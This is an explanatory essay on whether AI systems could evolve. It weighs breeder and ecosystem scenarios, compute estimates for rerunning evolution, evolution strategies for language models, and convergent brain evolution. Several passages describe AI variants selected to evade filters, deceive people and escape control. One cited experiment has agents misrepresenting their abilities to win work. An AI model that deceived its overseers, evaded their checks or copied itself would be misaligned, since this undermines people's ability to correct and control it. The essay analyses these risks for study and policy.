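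Harris therefore replaces the usual picture of a population wandering over a landscape with a tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Each program determines what its descendants are, and people decide how much computing power those descendants get. Fitness in this model can fall to zero, but Harris proves that it settles at the highest value the lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself. The second condition keeps a good design from being lost because all its descendants differ from it. The highest value the lineage can reach still depends on which programs can descend from its founder.

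### Why breeding might not keep AI under control

Speed matters more if nobody controls the process. In Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario, people keep control. Researchers already breed prompts this way, repeatedly rewriting them and keeping those that score best. In the ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they are good at spreading. In Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved without anyone designing them. Müller and colleagues regard selfish behaviour as the normal result when copying, inheritance, variation and selection come together in an ecosystem.

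Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects AI systems to become selfish even if none escape into the wild. According to *The Selfish Machine*, he argues that competition among companies already gives AI systems different chances of being kept and copied. Cooperation evolves in nature only under special conditions, such as close kinship or repeated dealings in which both sides gain. Hendrycks thinks those conditions are unlikely to hold between people and AI systems that outperform them in every way, so selection will favour systems that look after themselves.

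Müller and colleagues accept that breeding is safer than an open ecosystem, but they doubt that it stays safe. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which did not affect whether people could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, stating that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

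Attempts at containment can make matters worse. Suppose a filter destroys 99% of ordinary variants in each round but only 50% of a rare kind that can evade it, and that the survivors multiply equally fast between rounds. Each round makes the evasive kind 50 times more common relative to the rest. If it starts as one in a million, it outnumbers the others about six to one after four rounds. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI to be complete because partial control selects for whatever gets around it.

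### The case that today's AI is domesticated

Boudry has replied to this argument twice. He and a fellow philosopher, Simon Friederich, wrote *The Selfish Machine* in answer to Hendrycks, and in July 2026 he published a commentary on Müller and colleagues' paper in the same journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The commentary condenses a longer essay, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry objects that AI development is hardly natural selection at all, though he agrees that natural selection works as well in computers as in living things.

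Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, hold that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian process, individuals inherit nearly everything from a few parents, most changes are small, and nobody directs them. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another, replace whole systems at once, and choose changes because they have some idea of what the changes will do.

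These are largely the same features that Müller and colleagues list as reasons why AI could evolve quickly. Borrowing and foresight speed up change and make the process more like engineering. Both descriptions can be true, so whether the process counts as evolution matters less than who selects the systems. Boudry and Friederich say that people select them. A short version of the argument in Human Progress is that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 on its own after competing in the wild with other language models. Companies decide which systems to build and release, and their customers generally want systems that are helpful and obedient.

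Boudry also disputes the claim that more capable systems are harder to control. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability need not bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and uses the internet has abilities that directly affect whether people can stop it, so chess is a poor guide to controlling such an agent.

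Müller and colleagues had objected in their original paper that control over AI is not centralised. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and a platform may reward engagement or the evasion of filters even if the original developer rewarded docility. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes made the lineages diverge. A criminal who breeds AI for attacks is also selecting for what he wants. This answer preserves the definition of domestication but makes it less reassuring, because an AI system bred by criminals also counts as domesticated.

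His main claim is conditional. He thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or on purpose, and that they would be hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

### An experiment on who is in control

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when people set the rules of selection but leave the results to a market. Twenty copies of the same language model answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so three in a row bankrupted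 a new agent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. A new agent with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced each bankrupt one. For comparison, a third group lost two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Rule | Accuracy, first and last round | Average tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
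| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging the agents for tokens ruined their accuracy, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The charge selected for short answers, which left out the written working that helps models do arithmetic. One of the surviving prompts begins "You are a silent calculator". Nobody had told the agents how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned any of this.

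Accuracy also rose in the group with random removal. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have favoured careful prompts, and that selection only partly explains the 94%. The fall in the token market is the more convincing result because it went against this drift.

The agents were domesticated by Boudry's definition, because the researchers chose the rules and controlled all copying, but they still evolved a harmful trait. In Harris's model, if deceiving evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, selection increases both deception and real ability. He proposes objective criteria as a possible remedy, but a token count is objective and it still selected for useless answers. People who decide what to reward have less control over what evolves than the word "breeder" suggests.

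### The reply and Boudry's answer

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They repeat that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures, and add that deception would give AI systems leverage over people. They think the self-copying that some models have already shown could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

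In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the burning of fossil fuels and led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He grants that a narrower rule against catastrophes may be reasonable. He defends judging by behaviour on the grounds that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but the worry about AI is that one rare failure might harm millions of people, which a badly bred dog could not do.

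A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the deception works. Boudry argues that language models are different, because nothing about a model's future copies depends on whether it deceives people. He attributes a model's apparent deception to imitation of the human writing it was trained on.

Whether Boudry is right depends on the system around the model. In the simulated market, an agent's behaviour determined whether its prompt was copied, even though the agent had no information about the copying. If customers kept and copied the agents that seemed most impressive, agents that exaggerated could spread in the same way. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work, but each agent rewrote its own instructions, and there was no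 selection among agents. So the feedback loop Boudry requires is easy to create. His point still holds for a model that a company trains once and then serves unchanged to everyone.

The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and Müller and colleagues want people to approve any replication and to track adapters and merges as if they were genetic material. They disagree about how near the danger is, and neither side offers a measurement that could settle it.

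### Measuring whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh, who work in medical research in India, propose an assessment to fill this gap. They would examine five properties of an AI system together with its surroundings:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next;
- whether something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
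- whether rewards, market success or the need to avoid detection select among the variants;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

Of the features on this list, the simulated market had inheritance, variation and selection, but no independent copying and almost no access to the outside world, because its agents could only submit answers. An office assistant with access to cloud computers might be able to copy itself and act on the outside world, but lack the other three features. Neither would be evolving in the wild, and the simple division into breeders and ecosystems does not show that each would need different changes to do so.

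Rana and Singh would tie the release of a system to explicit limits. It could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, its variants would carry revocable signatures, and it would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance. Developers would also record each system's ancestry. These rules are mostly yes-or-no, and the proposal gives no number for how much variation or persistence is too much, so it would help an auditor more with clear cases than with borderline ones.

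### Control over selection and new architecture

Who controls selection is a separate question from what kind of mind would result. If Müller and colleagues are right and AI systems start to evolve in the open, the first ones would be descendants of today's models. Selection could make them better at hiding and spreading without changing how their units connect, just as a virus can become resistant to a drug while remaining much the same virus. If Boudry is right and people stay in charge, they could still breed an unfamiliar architecture by rewarding one.

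Müller and colleagues' definition of evolvable AI allows components and learning rules to change, but most current examples vary prompts, adapters or the code around a model. AutoML-Zero is an exception. It evolved short learning programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas that people already used. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, and the usual ways of merging models require matching layouts. Borrowing from existing models therefore makes this kind of evolution fast but also tends to preserve the architecture that people gave them.

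An AI that designed its successor from scratch would not have this limitation. But an experimenter can test a new prompt in seconds, whereas a new architecture usually has to be trained before anyone can tell how good it is. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment produced 1,751 prompts, all run on one model that a company had already trained. Comparing 1,751 new architectures would have required 1,751 training runs.

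## The case that blind search is too costly to produce any mind soon

Supporters of the third view argue that a search that relies on random changes would have to test so many candidates, and use so much computing on each, that computing power would run out long before a mind of any kind appeared. On this view, it hardly matters whether that mind would have resembled a brain. Supporters can still believe that evolution in computers would work in principle.

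### The evolutionary argument for AI

This view responds to an optimistic argument that evolution made human intelligence without understanding anything, so people, who understand a little, should be able to make it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way as early as 1976, comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before engineers did. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

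Moravec writes in an essay for Edge that the largest nervous systems on Earth doubled in mass about every 15 million years, growing from less than a microgram half a billion years ago to several kilograms now. He estimates that machines grow more complex 10 million times as fast, doubling every year and a half. At that rate, computers would complete in 50 years the roughly 33 doublings that took nervous systems half a billion years. He expects a robot industry to repeat the stages of animal evolution under commercial pressure, and adds that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

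His figures cover only the animals that evolution ended up with. The search also included the animals that died without improving anything, so an estimate of the computation it would take has to count them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, the success of blind evolution suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. In the second, engineers run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to us. Only the second version involves evolving a mind, and it also assumes that such computers will exist soon. Both versions assume that intelligence did not evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck.

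### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with the first nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers don't need to reinvent the cell. They count neurons instead of animals. Testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a mind probably means running it.

About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, so if every insect had as many, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is on the high side, since most insects are smaller and may have only a few thousand. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

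The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To fit a billion years into one, the computer also has to run 10⁹ times faster than life did, so the speed it needs is

10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹

where FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. Multiplying that speed by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total number of operations, or FLOP.

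| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| The same, with the cell divided into many compartments | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their own factors, but the lower one seems to be a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model needs 1 FLOPS, which gives a total of 10³⁴. A total of 10³¹ would require a model that needs only a thousandth of an operation per second, and they list none that low. The mistake doesn't change their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster.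 At that pace, computers would need about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOPS and about 120 to reach 10³⁴.

The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than that. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an influential AI forecast, estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP and that training computation has since grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the least demanding rerun of evolution would take more than 10¹⁵ times as much.

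Data centres also fall far short. A one-gigawatt data centre, about as large as any now running, can reach perhaps 10²¹ FLOPS with current chips, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. The least demanding rerun of evolution would keep ten trillion of them busy for the whole year. Those chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so the rerun would use as much energy as humanity now uses in 500 million years.

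If the compute per training run kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it would reach 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 27 years and the top of the range in about 45. The trend is unlikely to last that long, because part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year and running their chips for longer, and neither can keep multiplying for decades.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The forecast under review was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimated when people could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

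Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her arithmetic. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOPS, that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, and that they had about 10¹⁶ seconds to evolve:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's figure as 10⁴⁵, but her own text has 10⁴¹. Her figure is close to the 3 × 10⁴¹ at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, although she starts from worms and they start from insects. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a more detailed model of a neuron would multiply their figure by up to 10¹⁰.

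Cotra treated the anchor as a soft upper limit, because she assumed human methods were at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. According to the review, the main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually about tripled each year. But those gains came from better ways of designing and training networks, mostly with gradient descent. Developers have used these methods to make very capable systems with a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP, but the methods don't reduce the computation that blind search needs.

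Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the criticisms of the anchor and tried to quantify each. One critic would multiply the anchor's compute estimate by up to a million in case Earth was lucky. Another would cut the anchor's weight to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that people are unlikely to rely on them.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to cap the figure by converting the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into computation. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a human brain, both slightly below Cotra's number. These caps are hard to reproduce. About 5 × 10³³ joules of sunlight reach Earth in a billion years. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts, that energy would be enough for more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Sunlight therefore seems to allow far more computation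 than the anchor assumes, so it does little to narrow the estimate.

### What a deliberate search could save

Shulman and Bostrom expect that a search aimed at intelligence could need far less computation than natural selection, which had no such aim. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of the selection in nature goes into other contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and into removing the same lethal mutations each time they recur. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, make the tests harder in small steps, and intervene when the search got stuck.

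An engineer might also leave most animals out of the simulation. The estimate counts the neurons of every animal on Earth, and before farming, humans had less than one ten-millionth of those neurons. Simulating only the line that led to humans could reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, unless human evolution depended on having other animals to eat or compete with.

Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much all this would save. They write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which makes an enormous difference:

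| Saving | Cheapest estimate (FLOP) | Dearest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| 10⁵ | 3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

If the lowest estimate and the largest saving were both right, evolving a mind would take 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single modern AI chip can perform in about half a minute. Somebody would probably have done it by now, so they can't both be right. Applying the largest saving to the highest estimate gives about twice the computation of a 2026 training run, which is feasible. Reducing the lowest estimate by a factor of 10¹⁰ would leave enough computation to occupy a thousand gigawatt data centres for a year. The claim that blind search needs too much computation therefore depends on the savings being modest, and nobody has measured them.

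### Bodies, worlds and a space of designs

The estimates cover neurons but also leave out the bodies and surroundings in which those neurons acted. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. Its developers had to compute the state of the board as well as the network.

He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. Running one such world for all of Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible beside the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the brains. But 10²¹ worms would not fit into one Minecraft world. If each world held a million worms, the simulation would need 10¹⁵ worlds and 5 × 10⁴² FLOP, 50 times as much as the brains. Ahuja and Schmidt's collection includes an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules.

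Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A test of abstract reasoning could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life. They also consider giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world, where the physics needs no simulation, but then evolution would run at the speed of real life and might take millions of years.

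Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up when they realised that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might need, because the anchor was meant to rely on what evolution actually needed.

*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a problem that matters more for minds unlike a brain. Before a search can begin, someone has to specify the set of designs it can reach. In nature, chemistry and the growth of embryos supplied that set. Lin points out that nobody knows how to specify a set that contains a design capable of general intelligence and is also practical to search. If the set contains no such design, even 10⁴¹ FLOP won't find one, and the anchor is no longer an upper limit.

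### How many bits selection can add

Biologists have also tried to calculate a limit on evolution's speed by asking how much information selection can add in each generation. One bit rules out half the possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two breed. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most 3 bits per generation.

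The physicist David MacKay found in 1999 that the limit on how fast evolution gains information may depend heavily on sex. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If offspring combine the genes of two parents, it can gain a number of bits proportional to √G.

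For example, suppose the genome has G = 10,000 bits. Random genomes have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first round of selection raises the average to about 5,040. Without sex, the survivors are soon all copies of a few genomes, and further progress depends on new mutations. With sex, new combinations keep appearing, so the population continues to gain about 30 good bits per generation, slowing once most bits are good. Getting from 5,000 good bits to 9,000 takes about 150 generations with sex, compared with at least 4,000 without.

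Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this result, which conflicts with a limit he derived in 1995. He objects that the effects of genes on fitness combine more like a product than a sum, so a single zero makes the total zero. For example, a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, and a brain fails if its cells connect to the wrong partners. His limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per couple, whether or not it reproduces sexually. The limit applies to information that shows in the body or behaviour, and it covers the brain and all other organs combined.

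By this estimate, the brain gains less than one bit per generation. Human brains grew greatly over the past two million years, or about 80,000 generations, which would allow less than 10 kilobytes of new design. If Worden is right, a very small change to the design of a mammal's brain made an enormous difference to its abilities. A search that starts from nothing would probably be slow, but one that starts from an already capable system might need only small changes to make it much more capable.

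Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

ΔD is the information gained in one generation, in bits, and N is the size of the population. ⟨C⟩ measures how much fitness varies within the population. It is 0 if all candidates are equally fit, and 1 if half of them leave no offspring and the other half reproduce equally. The factor k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The older limits of about a bit per generation came from models with very strong selection and no role for chance. Weak selection on many genes at once yields much more information from the same variation in fitness. Many traits depend on many genes with small effects, so MacKay's model is less absurd than Worden suggests, though Worden's objection still applies to organs whose parts must fit together.

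The amount of computation an evolutionary algorithm needs depends mainly on how many candidates it tests. When a program keeps the better half of the candidates it tests, it can gain at most one bit per test under the formula, or two with sex. Suppose a mind takes a billion bits to specify. (The human genome could hold at most six billion, and Hledík and colleagues expect it contains far less.) The search then needs at least 500 million tests. If each test runs a simulated brain at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a year, 500 million tests take about 10³¹ FLOP, or one ten-billionth of Cotra's anchor.

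Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. That is at least 10²¹ times the minimum number of tests set by the limit on information, so the limit is not the main reason evolution needed so many. Evolution rarely gets a full bit of information from a test. If every candidate fails equally badly, ⟨C⟩ is zero and selection cannot favor any of them, however many there are. A blind search for a mind would probably spend most of its time in that situation, unless someone could design tests that reward small steps toward one.

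### Why a gradient gets more from each trial

Scoring a candidate produces one number, no matter how many weights the program changed. Backpropagation produces a slope for every weight, or a billion numbers for a network with a billion weights, and takes about as much computation as running the network three times.

Random changes also mostly go in useless directions. In a network with d weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√d of its length in the direction that improves the score fastest. That is a thousandth for a million weights and about one part in 32,000 for a billion.

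An evolution strategy is a kind of evolutionary algorithm that reduces this waste by averaging. The program makes N copies of a network, adds a different set of small random numbers εᵢ to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network towards the changes that did well:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Rᵢ is the score of copy i relative to the average, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has two weights. One copy changes them by (+1, +1) and scores 1 above the average, and another changes them by (+1, −1) and scores 1 below it. The average of Rᵢεᵢ is (0, 1), so the program raises the second weight and leaves the first alone. Both copies changed the first weight by the same amount, so that change can't explain why one scored higher.

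Blind search that averages over randomly changed copies of a network needs many copies when the network has many weights. For small changes, the agreement between the averaged direction and the true gradient is about √(N/(N + d)), where N is the number of copies, d is the number of weights, and 1 is perfect agreement. With 30 copies and a billion weights, the agreement is only 0.00017. Reaching 0.7 takes as many copies as there are weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis in which the difficulty of this kind of search grew with the square of the number of parameters. Most researchers assumed that the method could not work on large language models.

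### Evolution strategies for very large networks

Qiu and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong, at least for models already trained. They used an evolution strategy to adjust every weight of language models with up to eight billion parameters. Each step used only 30 copies of the model, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard reinforcement learning methods.

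| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

They also tuned the settings of reinforcement learning separately for each model, while the evolution strategy used the same settings throughout.

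Thirty copies were probably enough because the models had already learned a lot from text. A trained model is close to many slightly different models that do better at a given task, so the number of directions that matter may be far smaller than the number of weights. The competing method, reinforcement learning, was also weaker than an exact gradient, because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete and the method has to estimate which words led to it.

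Evolution strategies can also train models on scores that are hard to optimize with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to make a model's statements about its own knowledge match its actual answers. The score depends on how two separate outputs relate, and the strategy can score each altered model on both.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went further and trained a small language model from scratch. This did require large populations, and theirs went up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. To make such populations practical, they built each random change from two thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The method made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

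The model they trained this way predicted text with an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of the improved versions that developers normally use. Both results are far worse than those of large language models. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from random weights, but not that it takes less computation than backpropagation.

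Sarkar and colleagues also proved that as the number of weights d grows, the update of an evolution strategy approaches the true gradient if the random changes shrink faster than 1/√d. The proof concerns the average over all possible random changes, so a real population still adds noise. The result helps explain why the method can work in such large networks. But it also means that, under these conditions, an evolution strategy is largely a computationally intensive way of following the gradient and will tend to find what gradient descent would have found.

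Evolution strategies have an advantage where there is no usable gradient. The language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained stores its weights as small whole numbers and has none of the usual activation functions between layers. It relies instead on the computer capping numbers that grow too large. Backpropagation works poorly on such a network, so evolution strategies let people train a wider range of machines, including some that are less like a brain. But people designed both this network and the models that Qiu and colleagues tuned, and the search changed only the weights.

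Evolving the architecture itself would take more computation, since each candidate normally needs training before anyone can score it. The computation in one of the largest training runs of 2026 would be enough for about 2,000 runs the size of GPT-3's. At one or two bits per test, the search could gain at most 4,000 bits about the architecture, roughly the information in 500 characters of plain text. A language model that proposed promising changes could make better use of those tests than random changes would. Using smaller candidates would also help, since the same computation would cover two billion of them at 10¹⁷ FLOP each. But the search would then favour architectures that do well at that size, and these may not be the ones that become intelligent when scaled up.

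## What independently evolved animals and brainless organisms show

Evolution on Earth has produced clever animals more than once. Crows and octopuses solve unfamiliar problems, as apes do, although their lineages separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Whether they evolved one structure or several depends on what we compare, because animals with different circuits can behave alike, and embryos can build matching circuits from different cells. If the animals inherited a matching circuit from a common ancestor, that circuit evolved only once.

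### Birds and mammals

Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Like all birds, she had no neocortex, the layered sheet of cells that mammals use for most complex thinking. The neocortex forms in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and a bird's pallium is mostly clusters of cells, not layers.

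Even so, mammals, birds and reptiles all have circuits in the pallium made up of three groups of neurons. One group receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus, another combines them, and the third sends the result to the rest of the brain. Biologists have long disagreed about whether these animals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, or evolved it separately.

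Two studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 support the view that much of it evolved separately. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, examined when and where the neurons form. They injected chick and gecko embryos at three stages with a substance that dividing cells build into their DNA, so they could later tell which neurons had formed at each stage. They then compared the results with the known sequence in mice.

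| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Order in which neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Upper | Output neurons early, combining neurons last |
| Chick, lower circuit | Lower | Receiving neurons first; the last neurons stay outside the circuit |
| Chick, upper circuit | Upper | No link between a neuron's age and its role |
| Gecko, upper circuit | Upper | Output neurons first |
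| Gecko, lower circuit | Lower | Receiving neurons first |

The gecko results come from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests. But neither of the chick's circuits develops in the same order as the mouse's, and one grows from a region that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and the smell-processing cortex.

The genes that these neurons use also differ. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues sequenced the active genes in just over 3,000 early-forming neurons from each species and sorted the pooled cells into groups. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the circuit, came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, did. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, reached a similar result with 91,829 cells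 from adult chickens. Nearly every inhibitory type had a clear counterpart in mice. The excitatory types matched well in the hippocampus, which handles memory and navigation, but much less elsewhere. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and also found that inhibitory neurons are highly similar in birds and mammals.

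In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the developmental study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, and it weakens the case for independence, because birds and bats evolved wings separately but both evolved them from front legs. According to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles probably had all the main divisions of the pallium. It must also have had a thalamus and many of the inhibitory neurons. Birds and mammals could therefore have evolved similar circuits because they started with the same parts.

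The conclusion that the circuits evolved separately also depends on how biologists define an inherited type of neuron. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count neurons as the same type only if they develop in the same place and at the same time. Other biologists would accept neurons that use the same genes, wherever they formed. Zaremba and colleagues found a case in which the two criteria conflict. Two regions of the chicken's pallium grow from different parts of the embryo, but many of their neurons become nearly indistinguishable by adulthood. Cells of the same type in the two regions did not even differ significantly in which stretches of DNA were open for use. Doing a similar job seems to have made these cells alike, but they also had the same genome to draw on, and separately evolved minds would not.

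Fernando García-Moreno, who co-led both studies, says in the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) that "evolution has found multiple solutions for building complex brains." Birds and mammals do build their brains differently, but the finished circuits are alike, which fits the view that workable minds share a structure. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the growth of randomly wired networks and found that similar functional demands could have shaped the circuits in both lineages. However, "receive, combine and send" is such a loose description of a circuit that it also fits a thermostat with two sensors, so agreement at this level barely limits what a mind could be like.

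### Octopuses and comb jellies

Octopuses are more distantly related to humans. The last common ancestor of the two lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools.

Their nervous system also has an unusual layout. Roughly two-thirds of an octopus's about 500 million neurons are in its arms. Experimenters who cut the nerves between an arm and the brain can still set off a normal-looking reach by stimulating the arm. The brain can therefore leave much of the detail of a movement to the arm. Vertebrates have reflexes in their spinal cords, but none has most of its neurons in its limbs.

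Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, nevertheless put octopuses and vertebrates in the same class. They sort nervous systems by control flow, meaning the routes by which information gets from the senses to action:

- in the nerve net of a hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, nearby sensors and muscles work together without a centre;
- in a flatworm, signals run mostly one way, through a simple brain and out to the body;
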